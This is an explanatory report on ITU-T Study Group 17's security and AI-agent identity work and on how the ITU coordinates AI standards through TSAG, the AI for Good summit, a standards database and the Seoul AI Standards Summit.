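# ITU-T Study Group 17 and the ITU's coordination of AI standards

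## What is Study Group 17, and who else in the ITU writes AI standards?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies (ICTs). It has 194 member states, and companies, universities and other organisations can also join. One of its three sectors, ITU-T, writes technical standards. Of the other two, one manages radio spectrum and satellite orbits, and the other helps developing countries build networks. Study Group 17 (SG17) is the part of ITU-T that deals with security. Its best-known standard is X.509, the format of the digital certificates that let a web browser check which site it has reached. SG17 now also works on the security of AI systems and on the identity of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf.

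ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations, and governments and companies can choose whether to follow them unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Many are widely used anyway, because equipment from different makers has to work together and a common specification is cheaper than a dozen private ones.

A study group is a standing body of experts from governments and member organisations. It divides its subject into numbered areas of study called Questions. For example, Question 16/17 is SG17's area for AI security. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) sets the study groups' mandates every four years, most recently at WTSA-24 in New Delhi in October 2024. Between assemblies, the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) coordinates the groups, and a secretariat under an elected Director supports them. The Plenipotentiary Conference,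 where governments decide what the ITU as a whole may do, has authority over all these bodies.

Older documents place the ITU's work on AI in multimedia under Study Group 16 (SG16). That work now continues in Study Group 21 (SG21), which WTSA-24 formed by merging SG16 with Study Group 9, the group that handled cable television.

### From work item to Recommendation

A standard usually begins with a written contribution from a member. If the study group agrees, it opens a work item, which is a single document with a title, a scope and named editors. Experts under the relevant Question then draft the text over several meetings. If the draft touches on another group's subject, they send that group a liaison statement, a formal letter that informs it or asks for its comments. Once the text is stable, the study group chooses between two routes to approval.

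Most technical texts go through the faster process, called the alternative approval process. The study group gives its "consent" to the draft, and the secretariat posts it for a four-week last call, in which governments and member companies can comment. If nobody raises more than typographical errors, the ITU approves the Recommendation without another meeting. Otherwise, the editors try to resolve the comments, and the revised text goes through another three-week review or back to the study group.

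The traditional approval process is for texts with policy or regulatory implications, and it gives governments much more control. The study group first "determines" the draft, which means it judges the text ready for consultation but does not yet approve it. The Director then writes to the member states. At least 70 percent of those that reply must agree that the study group may consider approval at its next meeting, where a single government can block the text by opposing it. The process takes months at best. SG17 drafts about identity or personal data are natural candidates for this process, so they may be listed as "determined".

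Governments did not change these rules in New Delhi. The Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), a table of the assembly's outcomes, lists no change to the resolution on procedure, only a request that TSAG discuss revisions for the 2028 assembly. The main worry had been a proposal to let regional groups write their own Recommendations.

### Who does what on AI

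Study Group 13 (SG13), which covers future networks, is mainly responsible for AI in network standards. Its Recommendation Y.3172, from 2019, describes an architecture for fitting machine learning into a mobile network, setting out where the data comes from, where the model runs and how its output reaches the equipment. Y.3173, from 2020, gives a method for grading how "intelligent" a network is. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the ITU Council that March, lists newer SG13 projects on load balancing, communication between AI agents and a benchmark for generative AI in telecommunications.

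SG21 has the most AI work of any group in that report, with more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. They include JPEG AI, an image format that uses a trained neural network for compression. SG21 developed it jointly with ISO and IEC, the two other main international standards bodies. The group has also produced a standard on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It inherited Recommendation F.748.11, on how to benchmark the processors that run deep neural networks, from SG16.

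SG17's work on AI is more recent. According to the ITU, its emerging standards concern security threats from AI agents, frameworks for trusting them and the management of their identities. AI had already entered the group's work through its Question on spam, which the Internet Society points out covers the subject.

Several other study groups also work on AI standards. Study Group 5 has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, Study Group 12 uses machine learning to predict the quality of calls and connections, and Study Group 20 works on AI in smart cities. Study Group 2 deals with AI in network operation, and Study Group 11 with AI in signalling and testing. In total, the ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications. That figure includes drafts and documents other than standards, so it is a better measure of activity than of standards in force.

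Some technologies fall under more than one study group. When an AI agent buys network capacity for a customer, SG13 covers how the agent talks to other agents, and SG17 covers how it proves whom it acts for. If the same agent runs in a delivery robot, SG21 has an interest too.

Ideas that are not ready for a study group often start in a focus group, a temporary body that non-members can join. Its reports are not standards, though a study group may later turn them into Recommendations. SG13 has a focus group on AI-native networks, which are designed around AI from the start, and SG21 has one on embodied AI. The Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA) reports to SG17. Another focus group deals with AI and energy, and another with smart cities. Study Groups 5 and 20, respectively, do ITU-T's permanent work on those subjects.

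### Resolution 101 and its limits

In New Delhi, governments also agreed on a new AI resolution, the ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024). It instructs the study groups to keep applying AI to telecommunications and ICTs in the standards and guidelines they write, and to review their AI Recommendations periodically as the technology changes.

The assembly also instructed the Director to help members share information about ITU-T's AI work, particularly with developing countries in mind. Together with the ITU's other senior officials, the Director is to support AI for Good, the ITU's platform and annual summit on uses of AI, look for chances to cooperate with other bodies, and offer technical guidance on putting AI standards into practice. The assembly assigned no tasks to TSAG.

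The resolution's title limits it to AI "in support of telecommunications/information and communication technologies", and five of these six instructions repeat that limit in slightly different words. A strict reading would allow a standard for AI that manages a mobile network but exclude one for testing a model that screens job applicants. The sixth instruction, on AI for Good, concerns applications of AI to sustainable development in general, so the summit can cover health or farming more freely than the study groups can on paper.

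It is less clear how much the limit to ICT restricts the study groups, because "ICT" can cover a great deal of software and the ITU resolution extends to security, services and applications. A neural image format fits easily. SG21 has also written a standard for robots, which is harder to justify as ICT. The resolution's phrase "within their mandates" may be the tighter constraint in practice, since the assembly defines each study group's subject separately.

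### Coordination through TSAG

Resolution 101 leaves TSAG out, but coordination ended up there anyway. In May 2025, China's industry ministry (MIIT) and two Chinese companies, China Telecom and ZTE, submitted a paper to TSAG titled *Coordinated implementation of WTSA Resolution 101 on AI technologies*. Only people with an ITU member account can open it, so the public can see who sponsored the paper but not what they proposed.

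According to the ITU's *Report of the first meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2025), TSAG delegates stayed after a working session that May to talk informally about how ITU-T organises its AI work. Much of the discussion concerned the joint coordination activity on AI, a forum in which study groups and outside bodies compare plans. It belonged to SG13, and delegates suggested that its July meeting consider whether the activity should report to TSAG instead.

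It now does, after the TSAG working party that handles the work programme endorsed the move in January 2026, along with a new name and new terms of reference, according to the ITU's *Draft report of the meeting of WP2/TSAG* (2026). The move took the forum out of one of the groups whose plans it compares. The forum's two-year term still counts from May 2025, so it lapses in May 2027 unless TSAG renews it. At the same meeting, the working party put the new Question on AI security forward for adoption.

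The working party was also reviewing every forum of this kind, and it told several to hand their work to a study group. The United States asked TSAG to go further and advise against creating any more. The meeting instead encouraged study groups not to create new ones while the review continues.

The ITU working party agreed that a "lead study group" leads coordination on its subject but has no authority over the other study groups. Each group may write Recommendations within its own scope. If two drafts conflict, the chairs should try to resolve the conflict themselves, and the matter goes to the working party only if they fail.

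One example is trust, a subject close to SG17's AI work. WTSA-24 told SG13, SG17 and SG20 to find a way to coordinate on trust and trustworthiness. TSAG set up a joint correspondence group for this in May 2025 and closed it in January 2026. SG17 then asked to become lead study group on trust. SG20, which covers the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection), objected, and Russia wanted a survey of member states on the choice. SG17 got the job of coordinating the discussion but did not become lead study group. SG13 and SG20 can still write their own standards on trust, provided that these complement SG17's. This arrangement is weak, given that conflicting definitions of trust would do real damage, but a stronger one would need the consent of the groups that stand to lose by it.

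### The Plenipotentiary Conference and the dispute over remit

The study groups' AI work rests on a broader mandate, the ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022), which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest. In it, governments told the ITU to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and ICTs, and to foster networks on which AI can run. Negotiators combined proposals into the final text, including a European one and the draft in Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022).

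Four years later, governments submitted six proposals on Resolution 214 to the next Plenipotentiary, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, described them a week before the conference in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The United States wanted to narrow the resolution. Its proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI, and barred the ITU from work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The other five proposals, which Rutkowski called modest, came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam together.

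It is still hard to tell from outside whether the mandate changed. According to Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, the agreements reached in Doha cover AI and will determine the ITU's work programmes. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the priorities, which favours SG17. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts. The list of priorities does not show what became of the American amendment, and only authorised ITU users could open the provisional text when the conference closed, so the 2022 wording remains the latest that the public can read.

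Telecom operators already use AI to run their networks, and the governments behind Resolution 101 argued that such systems need robust technical standards. Developing countries have a further reason to want the ITU to work on AI, since it offers them training and advice along with the standards. Egypt made this argument in the ITU's development sector, where it proposed a resolution, since adopted, that directs the sector to provide technical assistance, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

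The main objections to the ITU's work on AI are that it duplicates what other organisations do and could stray beyond the agency's mandate. Governments acknowledged in the 2022 ITU resolution that UNESCO, the OECD and a joint committee of ISO and IEC were already working on AI. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) takes a middle position. EU governments support the ITU's work on AI for sustainable development, but want the agency to keep to its mandate and avoid repeating others' work. They also want no nominal growth in members' basic contributions, while the ITU secretariat has asked for extra money for AI. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, raised a related objection before the Doha conference, though it was not about AI. It opposed giving the ITU a larger role in Internet architecture and identifiers, which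 other technical bodies manage.

These objections are strongest against general work on AI ethics or regulation, where the ITU has no special expertise, and much weaker against work on securing the AI inside a telephone network. It is less clear how well they apply to work on the identity of AI agents. SG17's long experience with X.509 gives it a reasonable case for working on the subject, but many agents run on commercial cloud platforms whose owners can ignore a Recommendation.

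## How does SG17's security work reach the AI for Good summit, and what comes back?

The ITU held the first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. It organises the event with other UN agencies (53 in 2025), and the Swiss government co-convenes it. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) reports that more than 11,000 delegates from 170 countries attended in July 2025. Its *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries in 2026. That total includes the WSIS Forum, a separate UN conference on digital development held the same week, so it does not show that the summit grew.

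Much of the summit is speeches, demonstrations and competitions, but it also includes workshops on standards. These workshops cannot adopt Recommendations, but they are useful to SG17 because anyone can attend for free, while the group's own meetings are for members and invited experts.

The identity of AI agents is the clearest example of a subject that has gone back and forth between SG17 and the summit. SG17 ran a workshop on it at the 2025 summit, turned some of the results into new work, and launched a focus group at the summit a year later.

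### The 2025 workshop

SG17 held the workshop "Challenging the status quo of AI security" on 11 July 2025. AI agents had become a topic in the group only in December 2024. The group's managers set up a steering committee ahead of schedule to prepare the event, according to the ITU's *LS on SG17 AI For Good AI Security Workshop Report and Presentations* (2025). The ITU sent this liaison statement to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's core protocols.

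One session dealt with how an agent can prove its identity and show whom it acts for. People sometimes let software act for them by giving it their password. The software can then do whatever they can, and they may have to change the password to stop it. Participants wanted to replace this with authority that covers only a particular task and that the owner can withdraw. For instance, an agent that books train tickets might be allowed only to spend up to 300 euros on them before Friday.

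Delegation gets harder when one agent passes part of the job to a second, which passes part of it to a third. Participants called for technical limits on these chains, so that permissions do not spread further than the owner intended, and for cryptographic records that trace each delegated action. They also proposed a decentralised registry of agents and "agent cards" that would describe what an agent can do and where it comes from. But they warned against using one solution everywhere. A company can keep a list of the agents it runs, whereas a website's operator has to decide whether checking an unknown agent's identity is worthwhile.

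Another session covered human oversight. Agents produce work faster than people can check it, so the person responsible either delays the work or approves everything without looking. An attacker could exploit this by flooding that person with approval requests. One proposal was to require agents to show, before acting, that their actions satisfy a written specification. This seems workable for tasks with formal rules, such as tax returns, but much less so for tasks where nobody can define a good result in advance.

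Participants disagreed about when to start setting standards. Some wanted to begin a formal process in which many kinds of organisation would agree on the requirements. Others wanted to let several designs develop side by side and leave standards until the industry had converged. A premature standard could specify a design that developers then ignore. But waiting is also risky, and participants pointed to identity systems for people, which developed separately and remain fragmented. As a compromise, they agreed that the ITU and other bodies would start with shared requirements and best practices.

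In its account of the workshop, the ITU compared the field to computer networking 40 years ago, when the OSI model divided communication between computers into layers. OSI had mixed success. Engineers still use its vocabulary, and X.509 came out of the same body of work, but the Internet runs on the rival TCP/IP protocols.

### What SG17 did next

SG17 carried out the three plans made at the workshop, which were to discuss new AI security work at its December 2025 meeting, hold a workshop on digital identity in spring 2026, and propose a second security workshop for the 2026 summit.

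At the December meeting, SG17 drafted Question 16/17, on AI security. TSAG adopted the Question in January 2026, and the Director then consulted the member states. Every government that replied was in favour, according to the 27 April circular announcing the approval (ITU, 2026). The Question covers attacks on AI systems, the use of AI for defence, criminal misuse of AI, and the risks of adding AI to sectors such as health and finance.

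Some of the wording of Question 16/17 closely follows the workshop's conclusions. Participants had called for an OSI-like model for AI agents and a "trust control plane", a layer of software that sets limits on agents while they run, and the Question includes both ideas. This is good evidence that the workshop influenced the Question, but SG17 organised the workshop and wrote the Question, so the ideas may have originated with SG17.

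The workshop's findings on delegation fit better under Question 10/17, which deals with digital identity, because Question 16/17 excludes identity management. SG17 revised Question 10/17 at the same December meeting. The experts working on it now have to study how to create an agent's identity, tie it to an owner, delegate authority to the agent and revoke that authority. The text also mentions "Know Your Agent" checks, by analogy with the checks banks make on new customers.

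The promised identity workshop became two workshops. The first, the ITU's *Trustable and Interoperable Digital Identities for Human and Agentic AI* (2026), took place on 30 and 31 March. The second, the ITU's *Global interoperability for trust management of digital identity for humans and agents* (2026), was on 2 June, during SG17's meeting in Geneva, and sought agreement on core requirements. This second workshop had 239 participants, according to the ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of the SG17 meeting.

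The second summit workshop, "Designing the trust management for Agentic AI", took place on 9 July 2026. The ITU launched FG-TIDA, its focus group on the subject, the same day.

### The focus group on trust and identity

SG17 approved the focus group at its June meeting. South Korea had submitted a paper about such a group in May, *Regarding FG on interoperable and trustworthy digital identity framework for agentic AI* (2026). Only ITU account holders can open the paper.

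In the terms of reference, the ITU argues that identity alone is not enough, because knowing who an agent is does not settle whether to trust it with a task. Trust should also depend on how the agent behaves and who gave it the job, and a system should be able to withdraw that trust later. The focus group plans to produce:

- a common vocabulary and a set of use cases
- reference architectures for identity, trust and the discovery of agents
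- frameworks for establishing, checking and revoking trust
- security criteria and benchmarks
- a roadmap for later standards

An annex suggests more specific studies. One would examine the properties needed in a "delegation artefact", the digital record by which a person hands authority to an agent, and so would take up the 2025 workshop's call for limited, revocable permissions. Others would cover payments by agents (including the efforts of Mastercard and Visa), whether X.509 can be adapted for agents, and security gaps in open-source agents.

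The group is not allowed to work on agent protocols, AI governance or the content of digital IDs, which the ITU regards as a national matter. Leaving out protocols avoids competing with ones that developers already use, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools. But it also means the group's ideas about identity will have little effect unless the maintainers of those protocols adopt them.

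The focus group's work also overlaps with other work inside SG17. It is supposed to avoid subjects that a study group is already working on, and its chairs will settle doubtful cases with SG17's chair one by one. There could be many such cases. At the meeting that created the focus group, SG17 also opened work items on a data model for agent identity and on managing that identity with decentralised systems. An older item covers terminology, the focus group's first objective. If SG17's drafts advance quickly, the focus group's findings may come too late to shape them.

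The focus group's co-chairs are Debora Comparin of Thales, a French technology company, and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, an IT services firm. The vice-chairs are Liangliang Zhang of the Chinese company Huawei and Sounil Yu of Knostic, a US security company. Two of these companies also featured in the 2025 workshop, where Cognizant gave a presentation and participants discussed Knostic's work as an example. Comparin also chairs SG17's working party on digital identity, according to an ITU workshop programme (2026). Anyone from an ITU member country can join the focus group for free.

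The ITU scheduled the first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, and the second for late January 2027 in Geneva. In late November, the ITU's page for the group still listed the working groups as "coming soon". It is too early to expect published results from Paris.

The pace is slow for this subject. More than sixteen months separate the first summit workshop from the focus group's first meeting. Seizo Onoe, the Director of the ITU's standardization bureau, wrote after the 2026 summit that standards need to keep up with AI agents. Onoe (2026) noted in *AI for Good 2026* that automated traffic now makes up more than half of all Internet traffic, though that includes ordinary bots as well as agents. SG17's chair, Arnaud Taddei, defended the timetable in the ITU (2026) launch announcement, saying the group was "deliberately taking the time to get the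 foundations right".

### The AI security strategy and the replies to it

SG17 also tried to influence other organisations directly. After a 2024 workshop on generative AI, it set up its first correspondence group on AI security, and in April 2025 it set up another to write a strategy. The convenors came from China Unicom, Thales, the Chinese research academy CAICT and South Africa's research council, the CSIR. According to the ITU's *LS/i on the establishment of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025), the group was to set objectives, assess SG17's strengths and weaknesses, map what others were doing and recommend action. SG17 later told the IETF that the report of the 2025 summit workshop had "directly contributed" to this work.

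In April 2025, the group aimed to make SG17 "a central contributor" to AI security standards. By January 2026, it had the more ambitious aim of making SG17 the lead study group for AI security in ITU-T, a role that involves coordinating the other study groups but carries no authority over them.

In December 2025, SG17 sent a letter about the strategy, the ITU's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025), to TSAG and the other study groups. It also sent the letter to the European standards body ETSI, the OECD, a committee of the engineers' association IEEE, and the ISO/IEC committees on information security and AI. The IETF got its copy in January, when the ITU (2026) asked it for comments by 9 March.

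Little is public about what these organisations thought. Study Group 2 replied in February with the ITU's *LS/i/r on progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026), which only account holders can read. The IETF's public tracker marks the January letter "Action Taken" but doesn't describe the action. It marks the earlier letter about the summit workshop, which had a deadline of 1 December 2025, "Action Needed".

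SG17 made more concrete requests of the IETF in June 2026. In the ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), it listed 25 work items on AI agents, 17 of them new, and asked the IETF to produce its own table of where the two organisations' work overlaps. It also proposed agreeing on a common identity stack for people and agents, with layers for tasks such as identification, authentication and delegation. The two organisations would start from SG17's draft on terminology and design for agent identity.

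SG17's work overlaps with the IETF's. Comparin's slides, *Defining the layered identity management model for agentic AI*, use an example from WIMSE, an IETF project on how running programs identify themselves to each other. Asking the IETF to map the overlap makes sense because it knows its own work best, but the request also puts much of the effort on the organisation that SG17 wants to persuade.

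The IETF replied on 1 September, a day after the deadline. SG17 assigned the reply, the IETF's *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026), to Questions 10/17 and 16/17, among others. Only ITU account holders can read it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the IETF agreed to any of the requests. In July, SG17 had also invited other bodies, including the OpenID Foundation, to join FG-TIDA through the ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026). The foundation maintains a widely used system for logging in to one website with an account from another.

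### The June 2026 meeting and draft X.2211

SG17's work on AI expanded sharply at its meeting of 1 to 10 June 2026, which 410 people from 54 countries attended. The group opened 71 new work items, 18 of them under Question 16/17. Twelve of the 18 are draft Recommendations, all on the traditional approval process, and the other six are technical reports. The subjects include the security of autonomous agents, AI systems that look up documents before answering, and AI in physical machines. One report will assess how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, and another will cover weaknesses in OpenClaw, a software framework for AI agents.

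SG17 accepted 71 of the 78 new work items that members proposed (91 percent), and the ITU lists this as a sign of quality. It could equally mean that the group rejects few proposals. Opening a work item is much easier than finishing one. The meeting approved ten Recommendations under the traditional process, but none came from Question 16/17, and none of the texts that SG17 counts as work on AI agents reached approval.

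The most advanced of those texts is draft X.2211, on security requirements for AI systems, which SG17 determined on 10 June. It is about AI systems in general, but SG17 treats it as a foundation for its work on agents. According to the public summary in the ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), the draft identifies threats and sets detailed requirements for six stages in the life of an AI system:

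1. planning
2. data preparation
3. model design
4. training and development
5. deployment
6. operation, monitoring and maintenance

The draft adapts these stages from an OECD scheme. It also takes its model of an AI system from ISO/IEC 27091 and adds detail to the general measures in ISO/IEC 27090. The ITU (2026) posted the text for account holders only, so outsiders cannot see the requirements.

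SG17 started work on X.2211 in September 2023, almost two years before the first workshop on agents, so it did not come out of the summit. SG17 told SG13, ETSI and the ISO/IEC committees about the work at the time, and the ISO/IEC committee on AI replied that December. ETSI has since published a European standard on much the same subject, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Despite the early notice, SG17 and ETSI worked on security requirements for AI at the same time, and ETSI finished first.

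The draft's official status was still "determined" in mid-October 2026. SG17's next full meeting, from 20 to 29 January 2027, is the most likely time for its approval.

### Who writes the drafts

SG17's drafts depend on written contributions from members, and most contributions come from two countries. The June meeting received 221. The ITU gives the number from each country, and some of these numbers are fractions, presumably because it divides joint papers among their authors' countries.

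| Country | Contributions | Share of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 78.3 | 35% |
| China | 72.6 | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 18.5 | 8% |
| India | 11 | 5% |
| Japan | 10 | 5% |
| Canada | 6 | 3% |
| Ukraine | 6 | 3% |
| United States | 1 | 0.5% |

South Korea and China together made 68 percent of the contributions. The Asia-Pacific region made 172.9 contributions, or 78 percent of the total, although the region's share is 83 percent in the ITU's summary. Africa made 8.3, and Russia made none.

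These figures cover all of SG17's work, including subjects such as connected cars and quantum-safe encryption, so they are only a rough guide to who writes its AI standards. But the individual drafts show a similar pattern. All four supporters of X.2211 are Korean: the government, Soonchunhyang University, the research institute ETRI and the internet security agency KISA. Soonchunhyang University and the Chinese phone maker Vivo proposed requirements for it in *Proposal of new text on security requirements for draft Recommendation X.sr-ai* (2025). Two Chinese organisations, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Unicom, contributed revised text for the AI security strategy report in *Revised text for XSTR.AISec* (2025).

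None of this breaks the ITU's rules. Any member can contribute, and because approval requires consensus and a single government can veto a text, South Korea and China cannot get one approved just by writing most of it. One of the eleven drafts up for approval in June, a guideline on digital watermarking, did not pass, so approval is not automatic.

But an objection can only stop a text or force changes to it. The members who write the drafts choose the subjects, terms and threats. This matters in AI security because many of the leading AI developers are American, and a standard for agents will have little effect if those companies do not use it. The lack of American contributions is therefore a bigger problem for SG17 than the large number from Korea and China, whose experts are doing work that others have left to them.

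FG-TIDA may help with this, because companies do not have to join the ITU to take part and two of the group's four leaders work for American firms. But it reports to SG17, whose members will decide which of the group's ideas become draft standards.

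## What do the AI Standards Exchange Database and the International AI Standards Summit coordinate?

SG17 usually approaches other standards bodies one letter at a time, and most of the replies are closed to the public. The ITU also helps run two broader efforts to coordinate AI standards, a public catalogue and a conference. Their names are easy to confuse with each other and with a third:

- The International AI Standards Exchange was a day of sessions at the AI for Good summit on 11 July 2025, which the ITU organised with ISO and IEC.
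- The AI Standards Exchange Database is an online catalogue of AI standards, which the ITU launched on stage that day.
- The International AI Standards Summit is a separate conference that the ITU, ISO and IEC run together. They held it in New Delhi in October 2024 and in Seoul in December 2025.

Even the partners use the names inconsistently. IEEE (2025) called the catalogue the "International AI Standards Exchange" when it announced that the catalogue included over 100 IEEE standards. The sessions at AI for Good then became the "International AI Standards Track", the name used in the ITU's *International AI Standards Track during the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026).

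The Exchange day was meant for discussion rather than decisions. According to the ITU, it included a roundtable of 100 leaders from governments, standards bodies and companies. They wanted regulators to join standards work earlier and complained that laws such as the EU AI Act and US state laws need clearer definitions of AI terms. They also asked how a standard could require AI systems to be explainable when the technology does not yet allow it.

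### What the UN asked for

The ITU presents the database as a response to paragraphs 58 to 60 of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments adopted at the UN in September 2024. In paragraph 58, they called on standards bodies to collaborate on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. The next two paragraphs concern capacity building, meaning the training and resources countries need to use AI. The Compact is not a treaty, and ISO and IEC are not UN agencies, so the request does not bind them.

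The ITU also traces the idea of an AI standards exchange to these paragraphs. But a UN advisory body on AI made a more specific proposal that same month, and IEEE names the advisory body's report as the impetus. The advisory body wanted to bring together standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and members of an international scientific panel, according to ANSI's *UN Releases Proposed Framework for Global AI Governance* (2024). They would, among other tasks, keep a register of definitions and applicable standards.

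The database is roughly that register. The group that was supposed to maintain the register has no direct equivalent, although the summits and the AI for Good sessions bring together many of the same organisations for a few days.

### How the database works

The ITU, ISO and IEC were already working on the database in October 2024, according to the ITU (2024), and they finished it in about nine months. Their partners were IEEE, the IETF and the AI Standards Hub, a government-funded British project.

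Standards bodies supply the entries themselves, and a body that wants to join applies through an online form. Each entry has three groups of metadata, which the ITU describes as follows:

1. General information, such as the title, the organisation and committee responsible, an abstract, the type of document, its date, its status and a link.
2. AI use, which covers the industry, the application, any use cases and the "human-AI activity", meaning the human task that the AI system automates.
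3. Other attributes, such as whether there is open-source code and where to find it.

The database covers both drafts and published texts. Including drafts is its most useful feature for coordination, because a committee that finds a competing draft early can still change its plans. The database also covers technical reports and guides, so not every entry is a standard.

At the launch, Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, demonstrated a search for standards on AI in health. When he narrowed the results to IEEE, three standards remained, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Finding such standards by hand would have meant searching each organisation's website.

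The database links to pages where users can download the documents or find out how to get them, which may mean buying them. It does not hold the documents itself.

The catalogue had over 700 entries in July 2025. By June 2026 it had grown by about a quarter to more than 870, according to the page for the ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. The first contributors were the ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the IETF. ETSI has since joined, according to the slides for the ITU's *AI for Good* (2026), so some of the growth may come from adding ETSI's existing standards. The ITU probably supplies a large share of the entries, since its roughly 470 AI publications would make up more than half of them if they are all in the database.

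### What a user would still have to find elsewhere

Suppose a company that builds AI systems finds an entry for draft X.2211, SG17's text on security requirements for such systems. The entry could include an abstract and show that SG17 is responsible for the draft and that it is not yet in force. The filters might also lead the company to related work at ETSI or ISO.

The company would have to look outside the database for almost everything else. The link would take it to the ITU's website, where only account holders can open the draft. If the entry listed the text only as under development, the company would also need the ITU's pages to learn that SG17 had determined the text and might approve it in January 2027.

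The company would find it harder to learn how X.2211 relates to the standard that ETSI has already published on much the same subject. It would want to know whether a system that meets one standard also meets the other, and whether any customer or regulator will ask for either. The ITU lists no field for standards that overlap, conflict or depend on each other. Unless the abstract covers this, somebody has to read and compare the two texts.

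### The committee and the courses

In its 2025 report, the ITU promised that a coordination committee of the contributing standards bodies would oversee the database, decide which metadata it needs and make sure the bodies keep contributing. Jamoussi made the same promise at the launch. Nearly a year later, the database's page did not mention a committee, so it is unclear whether the ITU set one up.

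The status of the training is also unclear. Jamoussi said at the launch that it would arrive in 2026, and the ITU's slides from that year still listed it as "coming in 2026". The ITU now describes it on the database's page as access to courses from different providers, but lists none there. This matters most to developing countries, which are less likely to have experts who can work out from an abstract whether a standard is useful to them.

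### New Delhi and Seoul

Sources disagree about whether the New Delhi or Seoul summit was the first. In Resolution 101, the ITU's member states referred to "the first International AI Standards Summit" in New Delhi from 14 to 18 October 2024. techUK (2025), the British technology trade association, called the Seoul summit the first, and Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* called it "inaugural".

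The disagreement probably comes from the New Delhi summit's format. According to the ITU's *Year of Impact*, the summit consisted of sessions at other events held around the ITU's assembly, including a regional edition of AI for Good. The Auditor's *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024) records that the three organisations announced the Seoul summit on 14 October 2024, the day the New Delhi one began. The New Delhi summit did have one practical result, the three organisations' proposal to set up the database by 2025.

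The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards hosted the Seoul summit as a standalone conference on 2 and 3 December 2025, and South Korea's prime minister opened it. ISO's opening-day press release, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), gives an expected attendance of more than 300 participants from 65 countries. The ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), a report to TSAG the following month, gives about 270 from 49. The lower figures are probably more accurate, since the ITU reported them after the event.

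The programme covered governance and risk, standards and testing products against them, digital infrastructure, and help for emerging economies. Cybersecurity came under infrastructure, so SG17's subject was a small part of the agenda.

### The Seoul Statement

The main outcome was a one-page joint declaration, the Seoul Statement. The ISO press release about it carries a time of nine o'clock on the first morning, so the three organisations must have settled the text before most of the discussions took place. In it, they made four commitments:

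1. to take account of "socio-technical dimensions" when they write standards, meaning how an AI system affects people and institutions where they use it
2. to deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other
3. to strengthen an inclusive community of people and organisations that develop and apply AI standards
4. to improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on AI training and skills

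Nothing in the Statement is enforceable. The full text in the ITU's report sets no deadlines, targets or budget, and assigns nobody to check progress. Only the ITU, ISO and IEC made the commitments, so the governments and companies that came to Seoul took on no obligations. None of the four commitments concerns dividing up the work or avoiding duplicate standards.

The second commitment drew the most comment. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, took part in the summit and described what can go wrong when standards leave out human rights. *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) gives the examples of weak cryptography, biometric standards without safeguards against bias, and interception standards that make surveillance easier. It also criticises AI standards that defer to "applicable legal requirements",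 because people then get only as much protection as local law provides.

This criticism is relevant to SG17's work on cryptography and digital identity, although the alliance did not single out that work. For example, a standard that ties every AI agent to an identified owner could help a fraud victim trace the person responsible, but it could also help a government find out who is using an agent to publish criticism.

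The Global Network Initiative wants standards bodies to assess the human rights risks of their work and to support civil society groups that take part. It called the Statement "an important first step" and said the task now was to turn it into standards. That seems fair, because promising to deepen understanding falls short of promising to change any particular standard.

At the summit, Bjørn Berge, deputy head of the Council of Europe, described the Council's AI convention and HUDERIA as "a crucial bridge" to technical standards. The convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and HUDERIA is guidance on assessing how an AI system affects human rights. Engineers need something like this because they cannot test a product against a general right to privacy. But the convention binds only the states that join it, and standards bodies do not have to follow either document.

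Vimal Mahendru, an IEC vice-president, defended the Statement in comments to Tech.eu. He said it built on the Council of Europe's work and called the connection between technical standards and human rights a "necessary decisive step".

The public follow-up has been modest. The ITU's January report presented the Statement to TSAG for information and proposed no action. The ITU then scheduled a half-hour session on human rights and AI standards for 10 July 2026, at which the three organisations would give their perspectives. ISO and IEC also had two workshops in the programme. None of this shows that a committee has changed a draft because of the Statement.

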